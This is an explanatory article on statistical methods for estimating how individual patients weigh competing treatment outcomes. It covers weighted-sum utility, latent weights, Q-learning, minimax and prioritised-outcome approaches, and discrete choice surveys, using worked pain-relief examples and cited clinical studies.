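# Learning how each person weighs competing outcomes from survey answers and observed choices

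## Several outcomes, one decision, and people who weigh them differently

A medical treatment usually affects several parts of a patient's life, and patients disagree about how much each part matters. Statisticians in personalised medicine, the field that tries to fit treatment to the individual, have developed methods for making such decisions. These methods estimate a person's priorities from survey answers or past decisions, then recommend the action with the best expected result for someone with those priorities.

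Researchers usually name one outcome in advance, such as survival time or a symptom score, and look for the treatment rule that gives the best average result. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, object that this ignores the patient's part in the decision. Epilepsy drugs control seizures well enough that many patients can keep driving, but they also cause drowsiness and distraction. Zhong and Wang imagine a college student in a city who gives up driving to keep a clear head for coursework, then reverses the choice after moving to the suburbs, even though the drug and the disease are the same.

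Survey evidence suggests that patients with the same disease can want quite different things. In *Physical function and severe side effects matter most to patients with RA*, Schölin Bywall, Esbensen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 182 Swedish patients with rheumatoid arthritis whose first drug had failed. Each patient made 11 hypothetical choices between two treatments that differed in physical function, psychosocial function, the frequency of mild side effects and the likelihood of severe ones. The answers fit two patterns. For an estimated 43% of the patients, avoiding a severe side effect mattered most, and physical function mattered half as much. For the other 57%, physical function mattered most and severe side effects mattered least of the four, about a third as much as physical function. None of the disease-related variables the researchers tested predicted which pattern a patient belonged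 to, so a doctor who had only the patient's chart would have had to guess. The exact split is not reliable, because most of the roughly 933 people invited did not take part.

### Outcome vectors, weights and utility

A patient in pain must choose between two treatments. Two results matter, pain relief and mental clarity, each scored from 0 to 10, where higher is better. Treatment A scores 8 for relief and 4 for clarity, while treatment B scores 5 for relief and 6 for clarity. Each pair of scores is an *outcome vector*, the list of results that matter in the decision. A is better for relief and B is better for clarity, so the scores alone don't determine which treatment to choose.

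What settles it is the patient's *individual weights*: non-negative numbers, summing to one, for how much each outcome counts for this person. With two outcomes a single number is enough. Call it w for relief, which leaves 1 − w for clarity. The patient's *utility*, the single score that the weights give to an outcome vector, is the weighted sum:

utility = w × relief + (1 − w) × clarity

Treatment A scores 8w + 4(1 − w), or 4 + 4w. Treatment B scores 5w + 6(1 − w), or 6 − w. A is therefore better when 4 + 4w > 6 − w, which means w is above 0.4. Somebody with w = 0.8, who cares four times as much about relief as about clarity, gets 7.2 from A and 5.2 from B. Somebody with w = 0.2 gets 4.8 from A and 5.8 from B. The first person should take A and the second should take B, even though each drug would have the same effects on both of them.

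A clinic could instead combine the outcomes with one formula for everyone, which is called *fixed scalarisation*. With equal weights, it would compute 6.0 for A and 5.5 for B and prescribe A to both people, and the second person would lose one point of utility. Other ways of choosing the common weights, such as minimax weight tuning, which protects the worst-served outcome, still give both people the same w. Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018) make the general point in *Incorporating patient preferences into estimation of optimal individualized treatment rules* that where preferences vary, there may be no single composite outcome that leads to good recommendations for all patients.

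The threshold also shows roughly how accurately w needs to be estimated. Estimating 0.6 for a person whose true weight is 0.8 does no harm, because both numbers are above 0.4. Estimating 0.45 for a person whose true weight is 0.35 leads to the wrong treatment, but the loss is small, since that person gets 5.4 from A and would have gotten 5.65 from B. An error causes a large loss only when the true weight is far from the threshold and the estimate falls on the other side.

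A weighted sum is a strong simplification because it makes a step in relief from 2 to 3 worth exactly as much as a step from 8 to 9. In *Precision Medicine*, a set of university lectures, Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021) concede that this constant gain may be unreasonable in some settings. They also present a result of Butler and colleagues that largely answers the objection when there are only two treatments. If a person's utility never favours a treatment that does worse on both outcomes, some weighted sum leads to the same recommendations. In the pain example, a person's utility leads to either A or B, whatever its shape, and a weight on the right side of 0.4 leads to the same choice. That weight need not describe how the person feels about other pairs of outcomes.

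Weights also depend on the scales used to measure the outcomes. If the clinic scored clarity out of 100 and left relief out of 10, the same patient would need a different w. The arthritis figures similarly depend on the ranges used in the survey questions. The rate of severe side effects ranged from 1 patient in 1,000 to 1 in 10, and a narrower range would probably have made them look less important.

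### Weights that nobody can observe

No instrument measures w directly. Statisticians call such a quantity a *latent variable* and infer it from the things it influences. Kosorok and colleagues consider it infeasible for patients to name their own weights without special training, but patients can answer ordinary questions about pain, drugs and daily life, and their answers depend partly on w.

In an example with invented numbers, half of all patients have w = 0.8 and half have w = 0.2. This distribution of weights, before a particular patient has answered anything, is the *prior*. The clinic asks whether the patient would put up with a foggy head for a night without pain. Among patients with w = 0.8, 90% would say yes; among those with w = 0.2, 30% would. These answer probabilities for each possible weight form a *measurement model*. Multiplying the prior by the probability of a yes gives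 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for w = 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for w = 0.2, so after a yes the probability of w = 0.8 is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. This updated distribution is the *posterior*. Its average weight is 0.65, so A is the better choice. After a no, the probability of w = 0.8 drops to 0.125 and the average weight to 0.275, which is below 0.4, so the recommendation switches to B. The average weight is enough to compare A and B because utility here is a straight line in w.

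Most of the medical papers use slightly different notation for the same thing. The latent variable h can be any real number, and the weight is Φ(h), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ(h) always lies between 0 and 1, so h = 0 gives a weight of 0.5 and h = 0.84 gives roughly 0.8.

Evidence about weights comes from stated preferences and observed choices. *Stated preferences* are what people say they value when they answer choice questions, rankings or ratings. The arthritis survey collected these. *Observed choices* are decisions actually made by a person or by somebody acting for them. Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, use clinicians' treatment decisions as observed choices. They assume that clinicians try to do what is best for each patient by that patient's own priorities, but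 do not always succeed. This approach is useful because many clinics do not routinely record what their patients prefer, but all of them record what they prescribed.

Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. A hypothetical answer has no consequences for the respondent. A prescription reflects both what the patient valued and what the doctor believed about the drugs, including any mistaken beliefs. It also gives only a rough estimate of w. If a well-informed doctor prescribes A in the pain example, w is probably above 0.4, but we can't tell whether it is 0.5 or 0.9.

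### The outcome of the treatment not taken

So far we have taken the scores 8, 4, 5 and 6 as given, but in practice somebody has to estimate them. This is difficult, regardless of anyone's preferences, because we never see how a patient who took A would have done on B. Statisticians call the results that one person would have under each available treatment *potential outcomes*. We observe only one of these for each person, so we have to estimate the rest from people who took a different treatment.

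That step needs four standard assumptions, which Wang and Tom (2026) give in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*. *Consistency* means that the recorded outcome of a patient who took A is that patient's potential outcome under A. *No interference* means that one patient's outcome does not depend on what other patients took. This assumption can fail with vaccines. *Positivity* means that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. *No unmeasured confounding* means that, among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment was unrelated to their potential outcomes.

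Confounding can reverse which treatment looks better. Suppose half of the patients in the example have severe pain and half have mild pain. The severe patients reach relief 6 on A and 3 on B, and the mild ones reach 10 on A and 7 on B, so the averages are 8 and 5 as before. Now suppose doctors give A to 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones, and B to the rest. Average relief is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4 among those who took A and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.6 among those who took B. B now looks better on relief as well as on clarity, so no weighting of the two would lead to A, and knowing a patient's priorities perfectly would not correct the error.

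An analyst can recover the true gap of 3 points by comparing severe patients with severe patients and mild with mild, provided the records contain severity and some patients of each kind took each drug. Randomisation removes the need to record severity, because a coin toss cannot depend on how ill a patient is. With data from ordinary practice, the analyst must assume that the records capture such differences between patients, and Luckett and colleagues say that no observational data can verify this assumption. Methods that estimate weights usually require a further assumption about how preferences relate to treatments and outcomes.

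### Q-learning with one known outcome

Treating a chronic illness requires a series of decisions. A *decision rule* maps what the clinic knows about a patient to an action, and a sequence of these rules is a *policy*, which medical statisticians call a dynamic treatment regime. The *value* of a policy is the average utility a population would get by following it. The cleanest data for estimating a good policy come from a *sequential multiple assignment randomised trial*, or SMART, in which researchers randomise participants again at later stages.

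Judging the first treatment by the average final outcome of everyone who received it can favor the wrong one. Suppose patients who start on drug A end with a score of 9 if they continue with drug C and 3 if they continue with drug D, while patients who start on drug B end with 7 either way. In a trial that assigns C and D by coin toss, A averages 6 and B averages 7, so B looks like the better start, even though A followed by C gives the highest score.

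*Q-learning* avoids the trap by starting at the end. The Q stands for quality: Schulte and colleagues (2012), in *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, describe a *Q-function* as the quality of using a treatment now, given the history so far, and then following the best policy. For two stages and a final outcome Y, with a₁ and a₂ for the treatments, the definitions are:

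Q₂(history at stage 2, a₂) = expected Y, given that history and a₂

Q₁(history at stage 1, a₁) = expected value of the largest Q₂ over all a₂, given that history and a₁

The analyst first estimates Q₂ by regressing Y on the stage 2 history and treatment. The best second treatment for each patient is the one with the highest prediction. The analyst then replaces each patient's actual outcome with that highest prediction and regresses it on the stage 1 history and treatment. Under the stage 1 rule, each patient gets the treatment with the highest prediction from this second regression. If stage 1 has its own outcome, the analyst adds it to the highest stage 2 prediction before running the second regression.

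Wang and Tom work through the procedure on 500 simulated patients, with one health measurement before each of two decisions about whether to treat. Their stage 2 regression estimates the effect of treatment as 479.88 − 1.54 × the second measurement. The rule is therefore to treat when that measurement is below 312, where the effect is positive. One patient, at 330.79, was treated anyway, which lowered their outcome by an estimated 30 points or so. That loss must not count against the first treatment, so the stage 1 regression uses the predicted outcome under the best second decision. The resulting rule is to treat when the first measurement is below 204.

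Wang and Tom warn that the estimated policy may not approach the best one, even as the sample grows, unless the analyst specifies the regression for every Q-function correctly. A linear model can be wrong for an earlier stage even when it is right for the last one. Taking the maximum puts a kink in the stage 2 predictions, because a treatment effect counts when it is positive and drops out when it is negative. Averaging these kinked lines produces a curve that a linear regression may fit poorly.

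### From one outcome to latent weights

Ordinary Q-learning requires a single outcome that the analyst can compute for every patient. Work that replaces this outcome with a utility based on latent weights began with Butler's 2016 doctoral dissertation at the University of North Carolina, *Using Patient Preferences to Estimate Optimal Treatment Strategies for Competing Outcomes*. Butler derived a posterior for each patient's preference from a questionnaire and extended the idea to several stages, using patients' contentment with earlier results as further evidence. Butler's 2018 paper with Laber, Davis and Kosorok applied the approach to a trial of schizophrenia drugs. In 2021, Luckett and colleagues estimated weights without a questionnaire, using treatment decisions in bipolar depression. *Survival Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning to Evaluate Tailoring Variables*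 (Zhong, Wang and Wang, 2021) used preferences to balance quality of life against length of life over two stages. Latent Utility Q-Learning, first posted in 2023 and since rewritten, combines any number of outcomes over any number of decision points. In October 2026, Zhong and Wang introduced APP-RL, which allows more than two treatments at each stage and preferences that change between stages, and expresses the decision rules as trees that a clinician can read. Their evidence for it comes from simulated patients.

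## Choosing between one formula, minimax weights and a weight for each person

Estimating a weight for every patient takes more data and effort than the alternatives. A clinic can use one formula for everyone, or choose that formula's weights to protect the worst-served outcome. It can also work out the best treatment for every possible weight and let patients decide which weight fits them, or rank the outcomes instead of weighting them.

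In the pain example, treatment A scores 8 for relief and 4 for clarity, while B scores 5 and 6. Half of the patients have w = 0.8 and half have w = 0.2. Three of the approaches give these utilities:

| Approach | Patient with w = 0.8 | Patient with w = 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (A for all) | 7.2 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Minimax weights (B for all) | 5.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Known individual weights (A for the first, B for the second) | 7.2 | 5.8 | 6.5 |

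The last row assumes the clinic knows each patient's weight exactly, so even a perfect survey would add only half a point per patient over equal weights.

### One formula for everyone

Many clinical trials use a formula to weigh outcomes that nobody deliberately chose. When researchers combine several kinds of bad event into one composite endpoint, they usually count only each patient's first event. *Weighted analysis of composite endpoints with simultaneous inference for flexible weight constraints* points out that this gives all types of first event equal weight and later events no weight. A patient who goes into hospital and then dies counts the same as one who goes into hospital and recovers. The paper recommends choosing weights before the trial, often through a panel or from health economics. It also offers a test that covers a family of weights at once, for people who agree that death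 should count for more than a hospital stay but not on how much more.

Patients can supply the weights instead. *A patient-centered composite endpoint weighting technique for orthopaedic trauma research* starts from the average utility that patients give to each complication. For three complications a, b and c with average utilities u, the weight of the first is:

weight of a = (exp(u_b) + exp(u_c)) / (exp(u_a) + exp(u_b) + exp(u_c))

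The formula gives more weight to complications with lower utility. The paper's example is an invented trial of 1,000 fracture patients, where the complications are deep infection, poor bone healing and superficial infection. The choice of formula matters as much as the patients' answers. If utilities run from 0 to 1, this formula always gives a complication less than twice the weight of another, however strongly patients feel.

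There is a good argument for averaging patients' weights when everybody must get the same treatment, because the treatment that is best at the average weight also has the highest average utility. In the example, the average weight is 0.5, which favors A, though no patient has that weight.

### Minimax weights in a knee osteoarthritis trial

In *Precision Medicine Approach to Develop and Internally Validate Optimal Exercise and Weight-Loss Treatments*, Jiang, Nelson and colleagues (2021) chose common weights without asking anyone about preferences. They used data on 343 overweight and obese adults with knee osteoarthritis from the Intensive Diet and Exercise for Arthritis (IDEA) trial, which had randomised people to exercise, a weight-loss diet or both. The seven outcomes were weight loss, a general score for physical health, separate scores for pain, function and stiffness, compressive force,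 and the level of interleukin-6, a marker of inflammation. They compared 24 models, including a random forest (an average of many decision trees) fitted to a weighted combination of outcomes.

Jiang, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Background for "A Precision Medicine Approach"*, describe how they set the weights on three of the outcomes. For each candidate set of weights, they trained the random forest, derived a treatment rule from it and estimated the average of each outcome if everyone followed that rule. A randomised trial makes this possible because some patients happen to get the treatment that the rule would have given them. To avoid testing a rule on the patients used to fit it, the researchers left out one patient at a time, fitted the rule to the others and applied it to the one left out. They converted the three averages to percentiles and chose the weights that made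 the lowest percentile as high as possible.

The search first tried weights in steps of 0.1 and kept five combinations, then tried weights within 0.06 of each of these in steps of 0.02. This saves a lot of computing, because every combination requires a new model for each patient left out, and three weights that sum to one allow 1,326 combinations in steps of 0.02 but only 66 in steps of 0.1. The multiple-outcome forest was the best of the 24 models for pain, function and stiffness, while short lists of if-then rules did better for the other four outcomes.

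In the pain example, any common weight above 0.4 gives everyone A, and the lower of the two outcomes is then 4. Any weight below 0.4 gives everyone B, and the lower outcome is 5. Minimax tuning therefore leads to B, which has the lower average utility.

In *A Flexible Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Into Q-Learning*, Zitovsky, Wilson and Kosorok (2023) object that this approach ignores differences between patients and the possibility that some outcomes matter more than others. In the example, minimax would still lead to B if every patient had w = 0.8, and each of them would lose 2 points. A minor outcome can also determine the choice. Suppose the clinic adds dry mouth, scored so that higher is better, and A scores 6 on it while B scores 3. The lowest score is now 4 under A and 3 under B, so minimax would switch everyone to A because of a side effect that may bother very few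 patients.

Minimax tuning is most defensible when there is no information about preferences and every outcome on the list is serious. It then prevents a large gain on one outcome from offsetting a disastrous result on another. However, it protects individual outcomes rather than individual people. The same mathematics can also protect groups of people, for example by training a language model to serve its worst-off group of users as well as possible.

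### Units, standardised scores and overlapping outcomes

Suppose the clinic scores clarity from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10. The drugs and patients haven't changed, but A now scores 8 and 8, and B scores 5 and 12. A's lower score is 8 and B's is 5, so minimax switches from B to A. Equal weighting switches from A to B, because A now averages 8 and B averages 8.5.

Individual weights still lead to the same treatment choices after the change if the clinic converts them. A patient who was willing to give up one point of clarity for a certain amount of relief should now be willing to give up two, which turns a weight of w into 2w / (1 + w). The weight of 0.8 becomes 0.89, 0.2 becomes 0.33, and the threshold between the treatments moves from 0.4 to 0.57. The first patient still gets A and the second still gets B. If the clinic changed the scale but kept the old weights, it could choose the wrong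 treatment for some patients.

The percentiles that Jiang and colleagues used solve the problem of units, because doubling a scale does not change anyone's rank. But using them means assuming that a given rise in percentile is worth the same on every outcome. A barely noticeable improvement can move someone up many places if most patients have similar scores.

A more common fix is to standardise each outcome by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the treatments, because it shifts every treatment's score equally. But it can reverse a minimax choice. If average relief is 6.5 and average clarity is 5 on the original scales, subtracting them changes A's scores to +1.5 and −1, and B's to −1.5 and +1. The lower score is now −1 for A and −1.5 for B, so minimax leads to A, whereas it led to B with the raw scores.

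Dividing by the standard deviation sets an exchange rate between the outcomes. With a standard deviation of 3 for relief and 1 for clarity, A is ahead by one standard deviation on relief and behind by two on clarity, so B scores higher under equal weights. These standard deviations depend on who joined the trial. If the researchers had admitted only patients with similar levels of pain, relief would probably have varied less, and each point of it would have counted for more. An analyst who uses the weights elsewhere also has to use the original standard deviations.

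Overlapping outcomes cause a different problem, because equal weights count the same thing more than once. If the clinic measures clarity with two tests that always agree, equal weights on the three scores give A an average of 5.33 and B an average of 5.67, so adding the second test changes which treatment is chosen. The IDEA outcomes could have this problem because pain, function and stiffness come from one questionnaire, and equal weights on all seven outcomes would give that questionnaire three-sevenths of the total. An exact duplicate does not affect minimax.

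With individual weights, when two tests are duplicates, we can estimate only the total weight a patient gives them, not how the patient divides it, because no choice involves trading one off against the other. The division matters only when a new treatment improves one result and worsens the other.

### The best treatment for every possible weight

An analyst can also leave w open and report which values of w favour each treatment. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010), in *Inverse Preference Elicitation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, work out which preferences would be consistent with each treatment choice. They demonstrate the method on CATIE, a large trial of schizophrenia drugs, where the competing goals are fewer symptoms and less weight gain.

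With two treatments and two outcomes, the answer is a single threshold, like the 0.4 in the pain example. It depends only on how much the treatments differ:

threshold = clarity lost / (relief gained + clarity lost) = 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.4

The threshold differs between patients because the drugs affect them differently. For somebody who would gain only 1 point of relief from A and still lose 2 points of clarity, the threshold is 0.67. A doctor can turn a threshold into a question, such as "Would you give up 2 points of clarity for 3 points of relief?", which is much easier to answer than a question about w.

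The choice is more complicated when treatment has several stages. Suppose one starting drug leaves both A and B available later, while another leads to a fixed result of 7 for relief and 5.5 for clarity. The first drug is worth the higher of 4 + 4w and 6 − w, and the second is worth 5.5 + 1.5w. The second is better for weights between 0.2 and 0.6, and the first is better outside that range. People with strong and opposite priorities should therefore start with the same drug. To find this, the analyst must carry the stage 2 result back to stage 1 as a function of w, whereas ordinary Q-learning carries back one number for each patient.

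*Estimating optimal individualized treatment rules with multistate processes* (Bakoyannis, 2023) estimates one treatment rule for each set of weights on a short list, rather than for every possible set. A new patient gets the rule whose weights are nearest to their own. The weights apply to the time a patient spends in each state of health, and they need not sum to one. In a trial on head and neck cancer, for instance, time after the tumour has shrunk could count fully, while time with the initial disease could count fully, half or not at all.

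A short list is easy to explain, but it can lead some patients to the worse treatment. For example, one treatment might give 10 months with the initial disease and 2 months after shrinkage, while another gives 3 and 6. The first is better for anyone who values a month with the initial disease at more than 0.57 of a month after shrinkage. A patient who values it at 0.7 is closest to the half-weight rule, which recommends the second treatment, and so gets 8.1 quality-adjusted months instead of 9.

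Luckett and colleagues correctly object that inverse preference elicitation does not estimate any individual patient's utility, but a patient facing a single decision with two outcomes may not need an estimate. The method becomes harder to use as outcomes are added, because the boundary between treatments becomes a line or a surface and a doctor can no longer find out which side the patient is on by asking one question.

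### What a weighted sum can express

All of these calculations assume that utility is a weighted sum. Butler's lemma, the result that usually makes this assumption harmless with two treatments and two outcomes, has a precise condition, which Kosorok and colleagues state. For every kind of patient, as described by their medical data and survey answers, let R_U be the difference in expected utility between the treatments, and let R_Y and R_Z be the differences in the two expected outcomes. The lemma requires that

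max(R_U × R_Y, R_U × R_Z) > 0

The treatment with the higher expected utility must also have the higher expected result on at least one outcome. Then there is a weight, which may differ between kinds of patient, for which the weighted sum leads to a rule with the same value as the best rule under the true utility. This weight is independent of the treatment given and the potential outcomes, given the patient's data.

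If the better treatment for a patient has more expected relief, a weight close enough to 1 on relief will select it, and if it has more expected clarity, a weight close enough to 0 will. The same reasoning applies to more than two outcomes, as long as there are only two treatments.

The condition concerns averages, so it can fail for reasonable people. Suppose one treatment gives relief of either 0 or 10 with equal probability and clarity of 5.1, while another always gives relief of 4.9 and clarity of 5. The first is slightly better on both averages. A patient who dreads getting no relief may still prefer the second, but no weighted sum of the average outcomes will rank it higher.

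A third treatment, C, creates a more basic problem, because no weight makes it the best choice even though neither A nor B beats it on both outcomes. Suppose C scores 6.5 for relief and 4.8 for clarity, so its utility is 4.8 + 1.7w. This is higher than A's only when w is below 0.35 and higher than B's only when w is above 0.44. C comes closest at w = 0.4, where it is still 0.12 behind.

This is because C lies just below the straight line between A and B. The midpoint of that line has relief 6.5 and clarity 5, which is what a group of patients would average if a coin toss decided who took A and who took B. That average is better than C on clarity and equal on relief. But a single patient doesn't experience the average, and someone who needs relief of at least 6 to sleep and clarity of at least 4.5 to work can manage on C but not on A or B. If C scored 5.2 for clarity, it would lie above the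 line and would be best for weights between about 0.35 and 0.44.

Zitovsky and colleagues allow any number of treatments and still define utility as a weighted sum. Butler's lemma does not cover that setting, so linearity is a real assumption about patients. How much this assumption matters depends on whether there are compromise treatments like C and on how many patients have firm minimum requirements.

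People may also judge results against what they have now. Suppose two patients weigh relief and clarity equally but count any loss from their present state double. The first is on B. Moving to A would bring a gain of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and a loss of 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2, so this patient stays on B. The second is on A and would gain 1 and lose 3 by moving to B, so this patient stays on A. An analyst who saw only these choices and assumed an ordinary weighted sum would conclude that the first patient's w is below 0.4 and the second's is above it, when both weights are 0.5 and the patients differ only in where they started. To tell whether choices differ because of weights or starting points, the analyst needs to know each person's starting point and to see choices made from more than one starting point.

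### Minimum levels, sets of treatments and priorities

Some methods avoid stating weights. *Constrained optimisation* maximises one outcome while keeping the others above a minimum. If the clinic maximises relief and requires clarity of at least 4, everybody gets A. If it requires 4.5 and C is available, everybody gets C, and if it requires 5, everybody gets B. Duke, Laber and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes*, argue that choosing the constraints implicitly chooses a composite outcome, so the method needs strong clinical evidence for the minimum. Such evidence sometimes exists, for instance when a law sets the alertness required for driving.

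*Set-valued rules* recommend every treatment that the outcomes cannot rule out. In the example, they would return both A and B. This avoids claiming more than the trial data support, but it doesn't help the doctor and patient choose between the two.

Duke and colleagues rank the outcomes instead. Their motivating trial tested online programmes to prevent HIV and other sexually transmitted infections among adolescent men who have sex with men. The outcomes, in order of importance, were condomless sex with a casual partner, HIV testing, and confidence in using condoms. The most important outcome was clear, but there was no obvious way to combine all three into one score and no good questionnaire about preferences for this setting. Requiring a minimum level of confidence would also have been awkward, because it would have implied that risky behaviour with enough confidence is better than avoiding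 risky behaviour but lacking confidence.

Their method needs a margin for each outcome, within which differences are too small to matter clinically. It keeps the policies that come within the margin of the best possible result on the first outcome, then those that also do so on the second, and so on. If none of the remaining policies passes at some step, the method picks the one among them that does best on that step's outcome. If some policies pass every step, it picks the one among them that does best on the first outcome.

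If relief is ranked first, with a margin of 2 points for relief and 1 for clarity, treatments A and C remain because they are within 2 points of the best relief score, 8, and B is eliminated. Neither A nor C is within a point of the best clarity score, B's 6, so the method picks the one with more clarity. That is C, which no weighted sum selects. With a relief margin of 1 the method picks A, and with a margin of 3 it picks B. The ranking alone determines very little here, and the choice depends on the margins much as it would otherwise depend on the weights.

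In exchange, Duke and colleagues can prove a guarantee that clinicians may find easier to accept than a set of weights. If another policy beats the chosen one by a clinically meaningful amount on an outcome the method has considered, it must fall meaningfully short of the best possible result on some more important outcome. The chosen policy also maximises a large class of utility functions that respect the ranking, so nobody has to pick one.

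Comparing treatments two at a time does not work as well. To calculate the *win ratio*, a common measure in trials, analysts compare a patient from each group on the most important outcome and move to the next outcome if there is no clear winner. Duke and colleagues warn that such comparisons can fail to produce a best policy. For example, with a relief margin of 2 and no margin for clarity, C beats A because their relief is close and C has more clarity. B beats C for the same reason. But A beats B because its relief is 3 points higher, which exceeds the margin.

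Once they have a policy, Duke and colleagues still look for a composite outcome to describe it, because a single score makes it easier to compare policies and to test which patient characteristics matter. They choose the weights that give the policy the highest average score, requiring the squares of the weights to sum to one. When the composite is a weighted sum of standardised outcomes, these weights are proportional to each outcome's average under the policy, so they describe what the policy achieves, which is not necessarily what anyone values.

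### When one formula is the better choice

Individual weights are worth estimating only if people differ enough to need different treatments. If half of the patients had w = 0.6 and half had w = 0.9, all should take A, and a survey would not change anyone's treatment. If the weights were 0.35 and 0.65, a survey would raise average utility only from 6.0 to 6.125. Luckett and colleagues' model includes a common weight as a special case, so an analyst can check whether letting the weight vary with patient characteristics improves the fit.

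The treatments must also rank differently under different weights. In the IDEA trial, Jiang and colleagues found that diet and exercise together were best for most participants, and that a subgroup would probably do better with diet alone on two of the seven outcomes. The weights may hardly matter for most participants. CATIE is a better candidate for individual weights because Kosorok and colleagues report that the newer antipsychotics appeared to do better on effectiveness, while perphenazine, an older drug, tended to do better on side effects. A sensible first step is to estimate the best treatment for each outcome separately, since weights are irrelevant for any patient whose best treatment is the same for every outcome.

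Poor preference data can make an individual rule worse than a common one. Suppose a survey sorts the patients in the example into w = 0.8 and w = 0.2, and the clinic treats the answers as correct. Patients whom the survey sorts correctly average 6.5, and the others average 5.0, so the individual rule is better than giving A to everyone only if the survey is right more than two-thirds of the time. A clinic that knew the error rate could avoid the loss by updating from the prior. If the survey is right 60% of the time, a patient whose answer indicates w = 0.2 still has an expected weight of 0.44, which leads to A. But if the clinic's measurement model overstates the survey's accuracy, the individual rule can again do worse than giving A to everyone.

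Sometimes people have to get the same treatment or face the same standard. A hospital may be able to stock only one drug, and a regulator comparing two drugs needs an endpoint that means the same thing for every participant. A public service may also reasonably worry that individual weights would favour people who are good at describing what they want, or that patients who are used to poor health would report low expectations and get less. Anyone can challenge a single published formula. In these cases, a formula based on the average weight of the people it affects, with a minimum level for any outcome that nobody should have to give up, is usually the strongest option.

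## Collecting evidence of what each person values

A clinic that wants to use individual weights needs evidence from each patient before it recommends a treatment. It can ask patients to choose between described outcomes, rank them, or rate how important each one is. Once patients have tried a treatment, it can also ask how satisfied they are. Some of these answers narrow down a patient's weights much more than others.

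### Choices between two described outcomes

A *discrete choice experiment* asks people to choose repeatedly between hypothetical options. The researchers describe every option with the same list of attributes and change the levels from one question to the next, so the answers show how much of one thing people will give up for another. For the patient in pain, a question could be:

"Would you rather have a week with pain relief of 7 out of 10 and mental clarity of 5, or a week with relief of 4 and clarity of 7?"

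The first week has a utility of 5 + 2w and the second 7 − 3w, where w is the weight on relief. The first is better when w is above 0.4, so choosing it is evidence that w is above 0.4, and choosing the second is evidence that w is below 0.4. The first week has 3 more points of relief and 2 fewer points of clarity than the second. Treatments A and B differ by the same amounts, so the answer bears directly on which treatment to give. The question doesn't mention the treatments, because a patient who has heard bad things about a drug might reject it for reasons unrelated to w.

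Other questions test other weights:

| Relief gained | Clarity lost | Accepting the trade suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | w above 0.2 |
| 3 | 2 | w above 0.4 |
| 2 | 3 | w above 0.6 |
| 1 | 4 | w above 0.8 |

A patient who accepts the first two trades and refuses the last two probably has a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. This isn't certain because people make mistakes, especially when they value the two options almost equally.

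We learn little from a question whose trade-off is far from the patient's own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic considers a patient equally likely to have a weight w of 0.5 or 0.7. It offers 2 points of relief in exchange for 3 of clarity, which 27% of people with w = 0.5 and 73% of people with w = 0.7 would accept. If the patient accepts, the probability that w = 0.7 rises from 50% to 73%. If the clinic instead offered 4 points of relief for 1 of clarity, about 95% of people with w = 0.5 and 99% of people with w = 0.7 would accept, so a yes would raise the probability only to 51%. A refusal would be informative, but fewer than 3 patients in 100 would refuse.

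The questions in the table all have the same total number of points at stake. For such questions, the information that one answer provides about w in the usual statistical model is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the patient accepts the trade. This product is 0.25 when the patient is equally likely to accept or refuse and about 0.05 when p is 0.95, so about five of the lopsided questions provide as much information as one balanced question. If one option is better on both outcomes, everybody should choose it whatever their weights, so the question is useful only for catching people who aren't paying attention.

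### What patients with back pain will trade

Wilson, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *CAPER*, used a choice experiment to study non-surgical treatments for chronic low back pain. Their 211 respondents each answered 14 paired questions and two fixed ones. Seven attributes described each treatment: the chance of pain relief, how long relief lasted, changes in physical activity, the treatment method, the treatment type, the time it took, and its risks. Respondents cared most about the chance of relief, closely followed by better physical activity. They cared less about how long relief lasted, and comparatively little about treatment time and risks.

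Wilson, Denham and colleagues (2024), in *Preferences for risks and benefits of treatment outcomes*, asked 211 respondents about outcomes instead of treatments, which is closer to what an analyst needs to estimate weights. The attributes were fatigue, anxiety or depression, difficulty thinking and making decisions, pain intensity, physical abilities, change in pain, and the ability to enjoy life despite pain. The highest level of physical activity mattered most, with a coefficient of 1.6 to 1.98 (a larger coefficient means a stronger effect on people's choices). Avoiding cognitive difficulties came next, at 1.48. Avoiding severe pain mattered about as much as avoiding constant fatigue or near-constant depression, at around 1.

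Those last results are close to the trade-off in the pain example. If we treat 1 and 1.48 as the values of going from the worst to the best level of pain and of clear thinking, the average weight on relief is 1 / (1 + 1.48), or about 0.4. This is also the threshold between treatments A and B, so knowing the average would barely help a doctor choose for a particular patient. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the clinic's two scales cover the same ranges as the survey's.

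Wilson, Denham and colleagues found two groups of respondents. One, 56% of the sample, was more willing to accept worse outcomes. The other, 44%, was more averse to risk and had a stronger preference for the maximum benefit. Both surveys also linked preferences to patients' current condition, but they disagree on how disability relates to the value placed on physical activity. In the treatment survey, highly disabled patients put more weight on controlling pain and less on physical activity. In the outcome survey, patients with more disability had a stronger preference for physical activity. The different lists of attributes may explain this, but a clinic shouldn't guess a patient's weights from a disability score.

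A survey also cannot measure a priority that it leaves out. Morillon, Benkhalti and colleagues (2022), in *Preferences of patients with chronic low back pain about nonsurgical treatments*, included sleep problems in a choice experiment in Quebec, but neither of the Wilson surveys included sleep. In those surveys, a patient who mainly wanted to sleep through the night could only have expressed this indirectly, perhaps through fatigue.

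### Rankings and importance ratings

Ranking outcomes is quicker than answering a series of paired questions, but much less precise. With two outcomes, a patient who ranks relief first presumably has w above 0.5, and one who ranks clarity first has w below 0.5. The first patient should take A, but the second patient's ranking isn't enough to choose a treatment, because that patient should take A if w is 0.45 and B if w is 0.35.

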